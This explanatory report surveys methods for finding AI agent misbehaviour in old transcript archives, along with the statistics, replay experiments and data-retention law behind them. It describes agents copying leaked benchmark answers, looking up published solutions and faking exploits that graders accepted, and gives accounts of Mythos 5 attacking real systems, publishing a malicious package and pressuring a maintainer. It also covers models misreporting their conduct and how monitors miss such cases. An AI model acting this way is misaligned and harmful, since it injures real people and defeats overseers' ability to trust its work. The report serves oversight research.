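Stein and colleagues also used Meerkat, with Claude Opus 4.6, on public transcripts that nobody had fully labelled. They found two kinds of cheating, one in which the scaffold (the software around the model) supplied the answer and one in which the model took a shortcut of its own.

The leaked answers were for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The researchers examined 1,264 successful runs from seven scaffolds. The top-ranked scaffold, ForgeCode, automatically loaded a file of guidance that was not part of the benchmark. For a task about finding the best model on a historical leaderboard, the file described a failed earlier attempt and gave the expected answer. The agent copied the answer and then checked it against the same file. In another task, the agent was supposed to work out a network of causes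 from data, but it immediately wrote down the correct network and said it came from the guidelines.

Stein and colleagues confirmed nine runs with leaked answers across the two tasks. ForgeCode had 364 successes and a pass rate of 81.8%, which implies 445 runs, so removing only those nine would lower its score by about two points. When the researchers replaced every run that mentioned the file with results from another scaffold using the same model, the score fell to 71.7%, which would have moved ForgeCode from first place to fourteenth. That score may be too low, because much of the guidance in these files seems to have been ordinary advice about installing software. The researchers call this developer cheating, but the wording of the leaked file resembles an automatic report on a failed run, so possibly no one put the answer there deliberately.

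Most of the model shortcuts were on Cybench, where the agent found a published solution or answer online in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). In one, GPT-5.3-Codex spent about twenty turns trying to break a cipher, then wrote that it would check for public write-ups. Stein and colleagues say this kind of cheating is about four times as common as earlier audits estimated, but they are comparing their 16 cases with CAISI's four. The two audits covered different runs, so the higher count doesn't show that Meerkat is the better scanner.

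Meerkat also found a shortcut on BountyBench, where an agent has to demonstrate a vulnerability in real software. One agent could not start the software, so it wrote a script that checked the source code for the vulnerable line and then ran an unrelated demonstration. The grader accepted it. On Terminal-Bench, agents using the six other scaffolds attempted only one shortcut, which failed.

The audit shows that Meerkat can find important problems in real archives, but its success depended on the model. GPT-5.4 found only one of the two leaked answers, and GPT-5.4-mini found neither. Terminal-Bench has no complete set of labels, so the researchers can't tell how many leaks all three models missed.

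### From features to hypotheses

With Meerkat, the reviewer still has to write a rule. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents HypotheSAEs, a method that needs only a collection of texts and an outcome to predict. It is the predecessor of the method later used to find that LMArena raters dislike refusals.

Like that later method, HypotheSAEs uses a sparse autoencoder to find recurring features in the texts and a language model to describe them. But it first uses a regression to select the features that best predict the outcome, so the language model describes only those. To test whether the descriptions still predict the outcome, another model then applies them to texts not used in the earlier steps.

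Suppose a lab has 1,500 coding transcripts and knows which users complained afterwards. It uses 1,000 of them to find features and holds back 500. The regression picks a feature, and a language model describes it as "says the tests passed without running them". (All these numbers are invented.)

| Transcripts | Number | Complaints | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 1,000: feature strong | 100 | 40 | 40% |
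| First 1,000: feature weak or absent | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| Held back: description applies | 60 | 21 | 35% |
| Held back: description doesn't apply | 440 | 88 | 20% |

The difference in complaint rates is 20 points for the feature but 15 for its description. This may be chance, or the description may not match the feature well. Movva, Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much a poor match can cost on the same data, for an outcome between 0 and 1:

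difference for description ≥ difference for feature − (1 − m) / q

Here m is the lower of the description's precision and recall as a label for the feature, and q is the smaller of the share of texts without the feature and the share without the described property. If m and q are both 0.9, using the description lowers the difference by at most 11 points, so a 20-point difference can't fall below about 9.

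A lab that tests 20 hypotheses at the usual 5% level should expect about one to pass by luck. HypotheSAEs therefore requires a p-value below 0.0025 when it tests 20. The held-back result has a p-value of about 0.01, so it would fail, although it would look convincing if it were the only hypothesis tested.

On real data, the method proposed 20 hypotheses about which news headlines people click on, and 15 passed the test on held-back headlines. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that asked the reader a question got fewer. Across three real datasets, 45 of the method's 60 hypotheses passed, while three other methods each had at most 24 pass.

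The researchers also tested whether HypotheSAEs could recover a known answer. They marked Wikipedia articles on any of five topics as positive, without giving the method the topics. Of its five hypotheses, two matched a topic exactly and three were too broad or too narrow, such as one about roads in New York State when the topic covered the whole northeastern United States. This tests whether the method can propose something nobody described to it. But the topics fully determined which articles were positive, whereas a user's complaint is a much weaker signal of what an agent did wrong.

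In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe a method that doesn't need an outcome. It uses a ready-made autoencoder with about 61,500 described features and looks for pairs of unrelated features that often appear together. They tested it by planting ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained baseball rules in slang, and some gave conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The method recovered all these patterns, while a language model that read the collection directly found them only when the texts were in certain orders.

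Jiang and colleagues also found that Tulu 3, an open model, had learned from its training data to write "I hope it is correct" after math prompts in a particular format, a habit that nobody had planted. This fits Peng, Movva and colleagues' argument in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tools are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones.

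### Comparing groups of agents

Zhong and colleagues' tool, Hodoscope, proposes behaviours to check by comparing groups of actions, such as those of several models on the same benchmark. A language model summarizes what each action did and why, leaving out project names. Hodoscope places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights areas where one group has many more actions than the others. A person reads a few actions from each highlighted area and decides whether anything is wrong.

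On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted code, a cluster of git commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5. The agents had been recovering the deleted code from the project's git history, which nobody had reported for this benchmark. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. These figures are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that the benchmark has only 16 tasks. The four smaller drops would then be two tasks each, which is much weaker evidence that the history had raised scores than MiniMax-M2.5's drop of five tasks.

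Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a clear example of misbehaviour. On Commit0, the first clear example was the first action in Hodoscope's order and about the sixth in random order. On ImpossibleBench, it was about the fourth in Hodoscope's order and the 91st in random order. In an old SWE-bench evaluation with the git loophole, it was about the third in Hodoscope's order and the 29th in random order.

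The measurement depends on the reviewer recognizing the example. The researchers already knew about the git loophole on SWE-bench, so they would easily have understood the same commands on Commit0. Someone without that knowledge might have dismissed them, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Hodoscope is also less useful if every group misbehaves equally often, or if a behaviour occurs in too few runs to form a visible cluster.

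Researchers can add a newly discovered behaviour to a judge's instructions, but this doesn't always improve detection. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the judges' instructions, GPT-4.1's recall rose from 36% to 44% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. GPT-5.4-mini's recall fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because the examples led it to miss other kinds of cheating.

Other tools are designed to give developers a useful report. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Chatrath and Xue, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI in which one agent proposes patterns from small samples and another checks them across the whole collection. Engineers who used its reports raised a spreadsheet agent's score from 27.0% to 57.4%, about 14 points more than those who used reports from Claude Code. The reports therefore identified faults worth fixing, but they may have missed every rare fault,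 since engineers can double a score by fixing a few common ones.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) compares automatically proposed categories with people's lists of failures. One proposed category was for agents that announce a change of plan and never carry it out, a behavior that could not be described well using the existing lists.

### Recall for behaviour that nobody planted

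Few of these tests measure recall for undescribed behaviours. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but they planted only four patterns. A method that finds half of such patterns would find all four about 6% of the time.

Planted examples can also be easier to find than natural ones, because whoever plants a behaviour has to be able to describe it. About 90% of the labelled misbehaviour in MALT came from runs in which METR had asked for it, and the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it wanted to sabotage the task. A monitor that catches such statements may still miss an agent that never mentions its aim.

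Natural examples have a similar bias if people found them by searching. Suppose an archive contains 60 obvious cases of cheating and 40 subtle ones, and a monitor catches 90% of the obvious cases and 20% of the subtle ones. Its true recall is 62%. If earlier searches found only the obvious cases, a test based on those cases will give a recall of 90%.

This could matter in practice for MALT's unreviewed runs. If 6% of the 8,229 presumed benign runs contain some unlabelled behaviour, that is about 490 runs, nearly three times the number of natural examples METR has labelled. The original searches would have missed these cases, though many may be minor.

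*TraceDance* (2026) uses behaviour from real sessions with the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw, such as claiming that tests passed without running them. Models proposed candidate behaviours from 20,000 sessions, and people kept 28 recurring ones that they could locate from recorded events. These behaviours are more realistic than planted examples, but they leave out behaviour that is rare or hard to recognize.

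But planted examples aren't always easier to find than natural ones. A model wrote the misuse requests in Meerkat's tests and tried to make each one look innocent, whereas the agents on Cybench often announced that they were going to look up the answer. In MALT, the monitors did better on natural reward hacking than on sandbagging, most of which METR had prompted. The tests probably overstate recall most for behaviour that looks like ordinary work, such as an agent reading a project's history.

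## What a pattern found in old data can establish

Testing a scanner on labelled transcripts measures its recall and false alarm rate. A reviewer needs both to interpret what the scanner flags in an unlabelled archive.

### False alarms when cases are rare

Suppose an archive holds 1 million transcripts, and in 10 of them an agent broke into a real system. A scanner with 80% recall finds 8 of the 10. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, that adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only 8 of the roughly 1,008 flagged transcripts show a real break-in, so precision is about 0.8%, even though the scanner correctly clears 99.9% of the harmless transcripts.

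A second scanner that reads only the flagged records can remove most of the false alarms. In the table, the second stage keeps 90% of the real cases it receives and 2% of the false alarms. (These rates are invented.)

| First stage | Flagged by the first stage | Left after the second stage | Real cases left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% recall, 0.1% false alarms | 1,008 | 27 | 7 |
| 100% recall, 1% false alarms | 10,010 | 209 | 9 |

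These numbers support CAISI's choice of a first stage that flags too much. With the looser version, people have to read 182 more transcripts but find two more break-ins, which is worth the extra work.

The calculation is too optimistic if both stages make the same mistakes. A second judge built on the same model with similar instructions might keep half of the first stage's false alarms, leaving about 500, because those transcripts look harmful even though they aren't. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts avoided this by combining a scan for signs of internet access with a review by Claude.

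The number of flagged records is also a poor guide to prevalence. A reviewer could subtract the expected false alarms, but would have to know the false alarm rate almost exactly. In the example, where the true rate is 0.1%, a reviewer who assumed 0.09% would estimate about 135 break-ins instead of 10, and one who assumed 0.11% would get a negative number.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate from an AI judge. That caution applies to its estimate that Claude Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts as simulated in about 0.025% of training episodes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless episode in 4,000 would produce the same rate even if the behaviour never occurred. Anthropic quotes genuine examples, so the behaviour did occur, but the exact rate is less certain.

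### When a search finds nothing

An empty search puts an upper limit on how common a behaviour can be. If a share p of records contain it and the search catches each case with probability r, the chance of finding nothing in N independent records is (1 − rp)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / (rN)

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the behaviour were any more common than this, the search would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time.

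For 100,000 records and perfect recall, the limit is 3 in 100,000. At 50% recall, it doubles to 6 in 100,000. If a search with perfect recall finds nothing, the archive contains no cases, so the limit matters only for future runs of the same kind. At 50% recall, the archive might still contain four cases, since the search would miss all four about 6% of the time.

Reviewers seldom know their recall, the share of real incidents they find, with much precision. Anthropic's review found all four incidents it was already known to contain, but this only rules out a recall below about 47%, because a review with that recall would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). A cautious estimate would therefore roughly double any upper limit that assumes perfect recall, and more than double it for incidents unlike those four.

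The formula also assumes that the records are independent. Suppose the 100,000 transcripts come from 1,000 tasks with 100 runs each, and the behaviour depends entirely on whether a task has a certain flaw. Repeating a task adds no information, so the search covers only 1,000 cases. The limit is 3 in 1,000, a hundred times higher. Real archives usually fall between these extremes. In Anthropic's case, four of the seven runs that attacked real systems came from one exercise, whose fictional company shared its name with a real one. Thousands of clean runs of other exercises would not have revealed that coincidence.

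A large number of records does not help if most of them could not contain the behaviour. About 98% of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they could hardly contain a break-in over the internet. When UK AISI deliberately left internet access on in a cybersecurity evaluation of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A prediction based on a rate of seven runs in 481 million would have been too low by a factor of more than 10 million.

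### Hundreds of patterns in one archive

A reviewer with an open question, such as why users complain, may test hundreds of candidate patterns. Suppose 10 of 400 patterns really are related to complaints, and each test detects a real relationship 80% of the time. The reviewer will find about 8 of those 10 and, at the usual 5% significance level, about 20 unrelated patterns that pass the test by chance.

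| Step | Real patterns that pass | Chance patterns that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test all 400 on half of the data | 8 | About 20 |
| Test the survivors on the other half | About 6 | About 1 |

After one round, about 70% of the findings are flukes, and each might have a convincing explanation. Checking the findings against the held-out half of the records removes nearly all the flukes, because a coincidence in one set of records rarely recurs in another.

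This works only if the two halves are separate. If a reviewer splits the transcripts at random, runs of the same faulty task will land in both halves and the coincidence will recur. Splitting by task, user or month is safer. A reviewer also loses most of the benefit by adjusting the hypothesis after seeing the held-out results and then testing it on the same transcripts again. Kirgis and colleagues apply the same principle to AI judges, recommending that people check a judge's labels on transcripts nobody used to refine its written criteria.

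Another remedy is a stricter threshold for each test. HypotheSAEs uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests, giving 0.000125 for 400 tests. This keeps the chance of even one fluke below 5%, but it would also discard many real patterns. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of flukes among the findings. To allow 10%, a reviewer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no more than k × 0.10 / 400, and keeps every pattern up to that rank. If the last to qualify is the eighth, with a p-value of 0.0018 against a limit of 0.002, the reviewer keeps eight patterns. Benjamini–Hochberg seems better for deciding which transcripts to read next, since a wrong lead wastes an afternoon. Bonferroni is more suitable before a lab announces a finding.

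Both corrections require an honest count of the tests. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) for presenting an explanation suggested by the results as if it had come first. If a reviewer reports suspecting that a model flatters users late at night and then confirming it, they may have left out 399 other suspicions they also tested.

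Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a subtler version in 2013, which they called the garden of forking paths. Even a reviewer who runs only one test has a problem if different data would have led them to choose a different test. For example, after browsing the conversations, a reviewer might decide to drop the short ones, start in March and merge two kinds of complaint. Each choice is defensible, but five such yes-or-no choices allow 32 possible analyses, and the reviewer chose one based on what they saw in the data.

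Preregistration limits this by having the reviewer record the hypothesis, exclusions and threshold before looking, as OpenAI's researchers did for their GPT-5.4 forecasts. It is harder with an archive because someone on the team has usually read part of it. The team can still register a search before opening a part nobody has examined, or before next month's records exist. Exploration is still necessary, and Dubois and colleagues recommend it for turning a vague question into a measurable one, but they don't regard it as rigorous evidence on its own.

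A severe incident needs no significance test once people have confirmed that it happened. Kirgis and colleagues make the burden of proof depend on the purpose, and a few confirmed cases may be enough for a safety question such as whether a coding agent ever deletes a database. In one of 141,006 runs, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. A p-value would not change how serious this incident was, but people would need more than the one transcript to estimate how often it would happen again or to explain why it happened.

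### Replaying a transcript to test a cause

Throughout its attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated. The transcript could look the same whether it attacked because it believed this or had already decided to attack and wrote whatever allowed it to continue.

In July 2026, Anthropic adopted the first explanation. It wrote that Claude believed the systems it found were part of the exercise, and judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs an evaluation.) This was a reasonable first reading, since the instructions had ruled out internet access. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had also reasoned that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then decided that the internet was fake, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. In another incident, an internal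 research model stopped attacking once it recognized a real company, which Anthropic saw as a hopeful sign.

Resampling can test such an explanation. Researchers cut a saved transcript just before the action of interest, change one piece of evidence and let the model continue many times, while another model simulates the tools' responses. They repeat this without the change. If the model takes the action less often with the change, and the drop is too large to be chance, the change caused it. An ordinary search of the archive can't show this, because transcripts with different evidence usually differ in many other ways.

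Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, such as genuine certificate details, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside its intended environment in about 45% of continuations with or without the signs. If the model had found the attack acceptable only because it was confident that it was in a simulation, this much doubt should have made it attack less often.

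Stronger changes did have an effect:

| Change to the transcript | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations |
| A reminder of the permitted scope just before the action | Stopped in 90% |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
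| No reminder | Stopped in 0% |

Anthropic also showed the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classed 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It could therefore read the evidence correctly, but rarely did so once it was pursuing a plan.

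In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The experiments support this revision, but they don't show that belief was irrelevant. A model can write that the internet might be real while still considering a simulation more likely, and Mythos 5 mostly stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. The experiments also show that Mythos 5 would take a harmful action while in doubt, which is a fault whatever it believed.

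The hopeful sign from July also looked weaker after Anthropic replayed the internal research model from the moment it recognized the real company. The model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of backing away, the model would have had a 43% chance of doing so within 100 actions. If its decisions were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is right. The original transcript recorded only one favourable outcome, so it could not show how unusual that outcome was.

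Claude Opus 4.7, the model that attacked the company with the matching name, gave a different result. It had written that the company was real but part of the exercise. When the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years, the rate at which the model accessed the company's site barely changed (69% before, 67% after). A banner on the site forbidding access lowered the rate to 23%, and a message from the operator lowered it to zero. So Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, much as its reasoning suggested. Anthropic's July account attributed both incidents to a false belief about the exercise, but only Opus 4.7's behaviour changed readily when the researchers challenged that belief.

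Resampling has weaknesses too. The model continues from a record of everything it did before the cut, so it may carry on with an attack partly because it has already started one, as the effect of moving the reminder suggests. The replay is also a simulation, so a model that says it is in a simulation is now correct. Drawing more samples doesn't fix either problem, since they all start from the same history.

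UK AISI found something similar when it investigated its own incident, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into approving it. A long-running agent relies on a summary of its earlier work once its history becomes too long. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added up to 16 statements to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet was real. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample when all 16 were included.

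The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Since another team got this result from a different incident, the gap between Mythos 5's words and actions was probably not an accident of Anthropic's transcript.

For other models, the gap depended partly on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these experiments because it recognized the simulation too often for the results to be informative.

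### Written reasoning as testimony

Reviewers often read a model's chain of thought, or question the model afterwards, to decide whether a suspicious action was deliberate. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports how often models disclosed cheating in its cybersecurity tests, either in their chain of thought or when asked. UK AISI counted an action as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule in pursuit of an unintended shortcut. An AI judge labelled whole runs and single actions. The researchers revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms and used cases found by hand to estimate how much cheating it missed.

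The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in some runs, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs. These rates are lower bounds. When researchers asked the models about their conduct, they did not consistently acknowledge the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, in which case their answers were mistaken but not dishonest.

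The chain of thought often didn't mention the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. (UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so this part of the study leaves them out.)

A mention of cheating in a model's reasoning is much stronger evidence that the model cheated than silence is that it didn't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs contain cheating, and that the reasoning mentions cheating in half of those runs and in 1% of the honest ones. Cheating then occurred in 50 of the 59 runs that mention it (85%) and in 50 of the 941 that don't (5%), compared with 10% of all runs.

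| Reasoning | Runs with cheating | Honest runs | Share with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions cheating | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| Doesn't mention it | 50 | 891 | 5% |

A reviewer who finds a mention has probably found a case. One who finds none has only lowered the probability from 10% to 5%.

Järviniemi and colleagues similarly found explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. A search for such reasoning would have missed at least 43% of the runs with an attack from each model they compared.

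When a model does explain itself, a reviewer has to check the explanation against the rest of the record. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. But a human who programs with Claude's help would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had been honestly confused, it would probably have made some mistakes in the other direction.

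Similar arguments explain why one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the PyPI attack. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Removing it doesn't always help, though. In the internal research model's transcript, the monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the messages and tool calls. It caught the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Running the monitor with and without the reasoning, and reading the cases where the results differ, would have caught both incidents.

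When a model is questioned later about what it did, its answers depend on how the question is framed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when told that it was writing a private note the operators would not read. In 75% of samples, Opus 4.7 answered that it was authorized to access the real company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company, the model always conceded that it had none. The concession was correct, but a pointed question can also push a model into retracting a true answer. Asking the same question in a run where the authorization was genuine would help to show whether the model was correcting an error or yielding to pressure.

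### Whether the signal was there all along

Known cases are a poor guide to how well retrospective review works, because they include only the problems that somebody found. If labs published only their successful searches, 20 published successes could come from 25 searches (an 80% success rate) or from 500 (4%), and readers couldn't tell which. Known cases also don't show how many problems remain, since the ones still hidden may be harder to find.

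Records can contain evidence of a problem before anyone has a practical way to find it, so a later discovery doesn't necessarily mean that the people who kept the records were careless. For example, the hh-rlhf comparisons reflected raters' preference for agreement from the start, but measuring it was impractical until language models could label text reliably.

The criticism is fairer for Anthropic's April incidents. Models available at the time could have read the transcripts, and one obvious thing to check is whether an agent has left its test environment.

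Mythos 5 is a harder case. Anthropic trained two versions, one with early tasks designed to teach the model its limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model for accepting that. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

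Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake, based on a later experiment in which it resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. A team that delayed a release for every drop as small as the one in the original scores would mostly have been reacting to noise, even though that drop looks like a warning in hindsight.

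A lab could test whether a problem was detectable earlier by giving reviewers the archive as it stood before the discovery, without telling them what the problem was, and mixing in archives from models with no known problem. If the reviewers list the real problem among their first three suspicions, and raise few comparable suspicions about the other models, the evidence was clear enough to act on. If the real problem is one of fifty equally plausible suspicions, the archive contained the evidence, but someone would have had to investigate up to fifty leads to find the problem.

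## Signals that archives lack or readers cannot see

An old archive is a fair test of what reviewers would suspect only if it still holds the evidence. The developer may never have recorded the relevant part of a run, or may have deleted it to keep a promise to users. In some experiments, the evidence was in the data, but neither people nor language models could read it.

### Parts of a run that nobody saved

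Kirgis and colleagues divide a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. How much a missing part matters depends on what the reader is trying to find out. A reader may need only the execution to tell whether an agent took some capable action, but needs the inputs too when searching for reward hacking.

| Missing record | Part of the run | Question a reviewer can't answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
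| System prompt and task rules | Inputs | Did the agent break a rule? |
| Results of tool calls | Execution | Did the agent misreport what it found? |
| State of files and services | Execution | What did the agent's commands change? |
| Full chain of thought | Execution | Did the agent consider cheating before it answered honestly? |
| The grader's input, criteria and decision | Outputs | Did the agent fail, or did the grader make a mistake? |

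A study of airline customer service agents included 13 valid tasks in which a simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, granting refunds, credits or upgrades that it should have refused. A transcript in which the agent wrongly refunds a ticket looks like good service to a reader who doesn't have the policy.

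A lab that kept the scores but not the grader's records can't tell whether a lower score means a worse model or stricter grading, because an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same answer and answer keys change. These records are easy to overlook because the score seems to make them unnecessary.

Some developers give customers a summary of the chain of thought instead of the original, as OpenAI has done since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. A scanner that reads summaries can find only what the summarizer kept. Suppose a model mentions cheating in half of the runs where it cheats, and the summaries preserve 60% of those mentions. A scanner looking for those mentions in the summaries can then find at most 30% of the runs with cheating.

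Without old checkpoints, a lab can establish that its finished model has a habit but not when in training the habit began. A written description of a checkpoint can't replace the weights, because the description may be wrong. For example, PolyPythia, a family of small open models, includes some that were meant to differ in their random starting weights. Because the weights were public, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the released models had the same starting weights, and they trained two replacements.

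### Recomputing activations

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Developers seldom store them because they take up so much space. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and each passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that makes about 1.3 megabytes per token, while the token itself needs about four bytes. The activations for a million-token transcript would take up about 1.3 terabytes.

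However, the activations depend only on the weights and the text, so a lab that has kept both can recover the activations by running the saved text through the model once. The weights of Llama 3.1 70B take up about 140 gigabytes, as much as the activations for roughly 107,000 tokens, but are enough to recompute the activations for every transcript the model ever produced. Random sampling is not an obstacle because the model doesn't have to generate new text. Small numerical differences between computers will alter the activations slightly but can't change the saved text.

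Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, used this approach on models that had picked up a liking for an animal during fine-tuning. They ran the same prompts through each model as it was before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference:

v = average over prompts of (activations after − activations before)

Adding v to the original model's activations made it express the preference much more often, without any fine-tuning. When the researchers undid the change along v in the fine-tuned model, more than half of the preference disappeared. They needed the prompts and both sets of weights for this, so a lab that had kept only the fine-tuned model could not have done it.

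Labs have good reason to keep the weights of any model whose transcripts might matter later. If researchers develop a reliable detector for deception in activations in 2028, a lab could apply it to transcripts from 2026, but only if it still has the models that produced them. It would also need the exact tokens, including the system prompt, any hidden reasoning and the markers that separate speakers, so text copied from a chat window would not be enough.

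Recomputing activations takes more storage for reinforcement learning because the weights change at every step. Saving a 70-billion-parameter model at each of 200 steps would take 28 terabytes. Saving every tenth step would take 2.8 terabytes, but the recomputed activations for most rollouts would then be approximate.

### Conversations that a lab may not keep

Labs have more freedom with their own test runs than with users' conversations. Users can often opt out of having their conversations used to improve models. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer does not store their prompts or the model's replies. In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of its consumer products to choose whether it could train on their conversations, which it would keep for five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they did not.

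Opt-outs can make an archive unrepresentative as well as smaller. Suppose 30% of users opt out, and a failure occurs in 20 per 100,000 of their conversations but 10 per 100,000 of other users' conversations. If all users chat equally often, the true rate is 13 per 100,000, but the lab will measure 10. People who opt out may well discuss more sensitive subjects, so a difference like this is plausible. OpenAI's forecasts of how new models would behave could have the same bias, since they used only conversations from users who had allowed their use.

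The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for a stated purpose and bars them from later using it for an incompatible one. They may keep the data in a form that identifies people for only as long as the stated purpose requires.

The GDPR relaxes both limits for scientific research, including privately funded research, if the researchers take precautions such as replacing names with codes. Researchers can also refuse a request for erasure if it would seriously impair the research. A safety team that studies old conversations and publishes its methods can reasonably claim these exceptions. The work of a team that searches old conversations to decide whether to launch a product is closer to ordinary business, and its company would have a stronger legal position if it had told users beforehand that it reviews conversations for safety.

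The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires some records to exist. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or policing, must be able to log events automatically so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute describes the same minimum for organizations that use these systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, the National Law Review reports.

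These duties will do little to help the searches described so far. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so it doesn't require developers to keep rollouts or pre-release evaluation transcripts. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the input data that led to a match, but they need not include faces that the system should have matched but didn't, so a reviewer could use them to estimate the system's precision but not its recall.

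A court can also stop a company from deleting records. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, which wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days. It objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users, but lost in June. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention contracts.

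OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, after both sides agreed to lift it. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and continue preserving data from accounts the newspaper had flagged. In January 2026, district judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million older conversations with identifying details removed.

The main argument for keeping records longer is that questions often arise long after the records are made. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August, and a lab that deleted evaluation transcripts after six months would have lost the evidence by then. Judges also improve, and a lab can run a better judge only on conversations it has kept. Finding rare failures also requires a large archive.

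The argument for deletion starts with privacy, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs. A stored conversation can be stolen, brought into a lawsuit, or used for other purposes by a company's future management. Removing names offers limited protection if a user has described her job, her town and her diagnosis. People who expect a company to keep what they write may also stop asking for help they need. Users also can't rely on a promise to delete if the company drops it whenever the data might be useful, even for safety.

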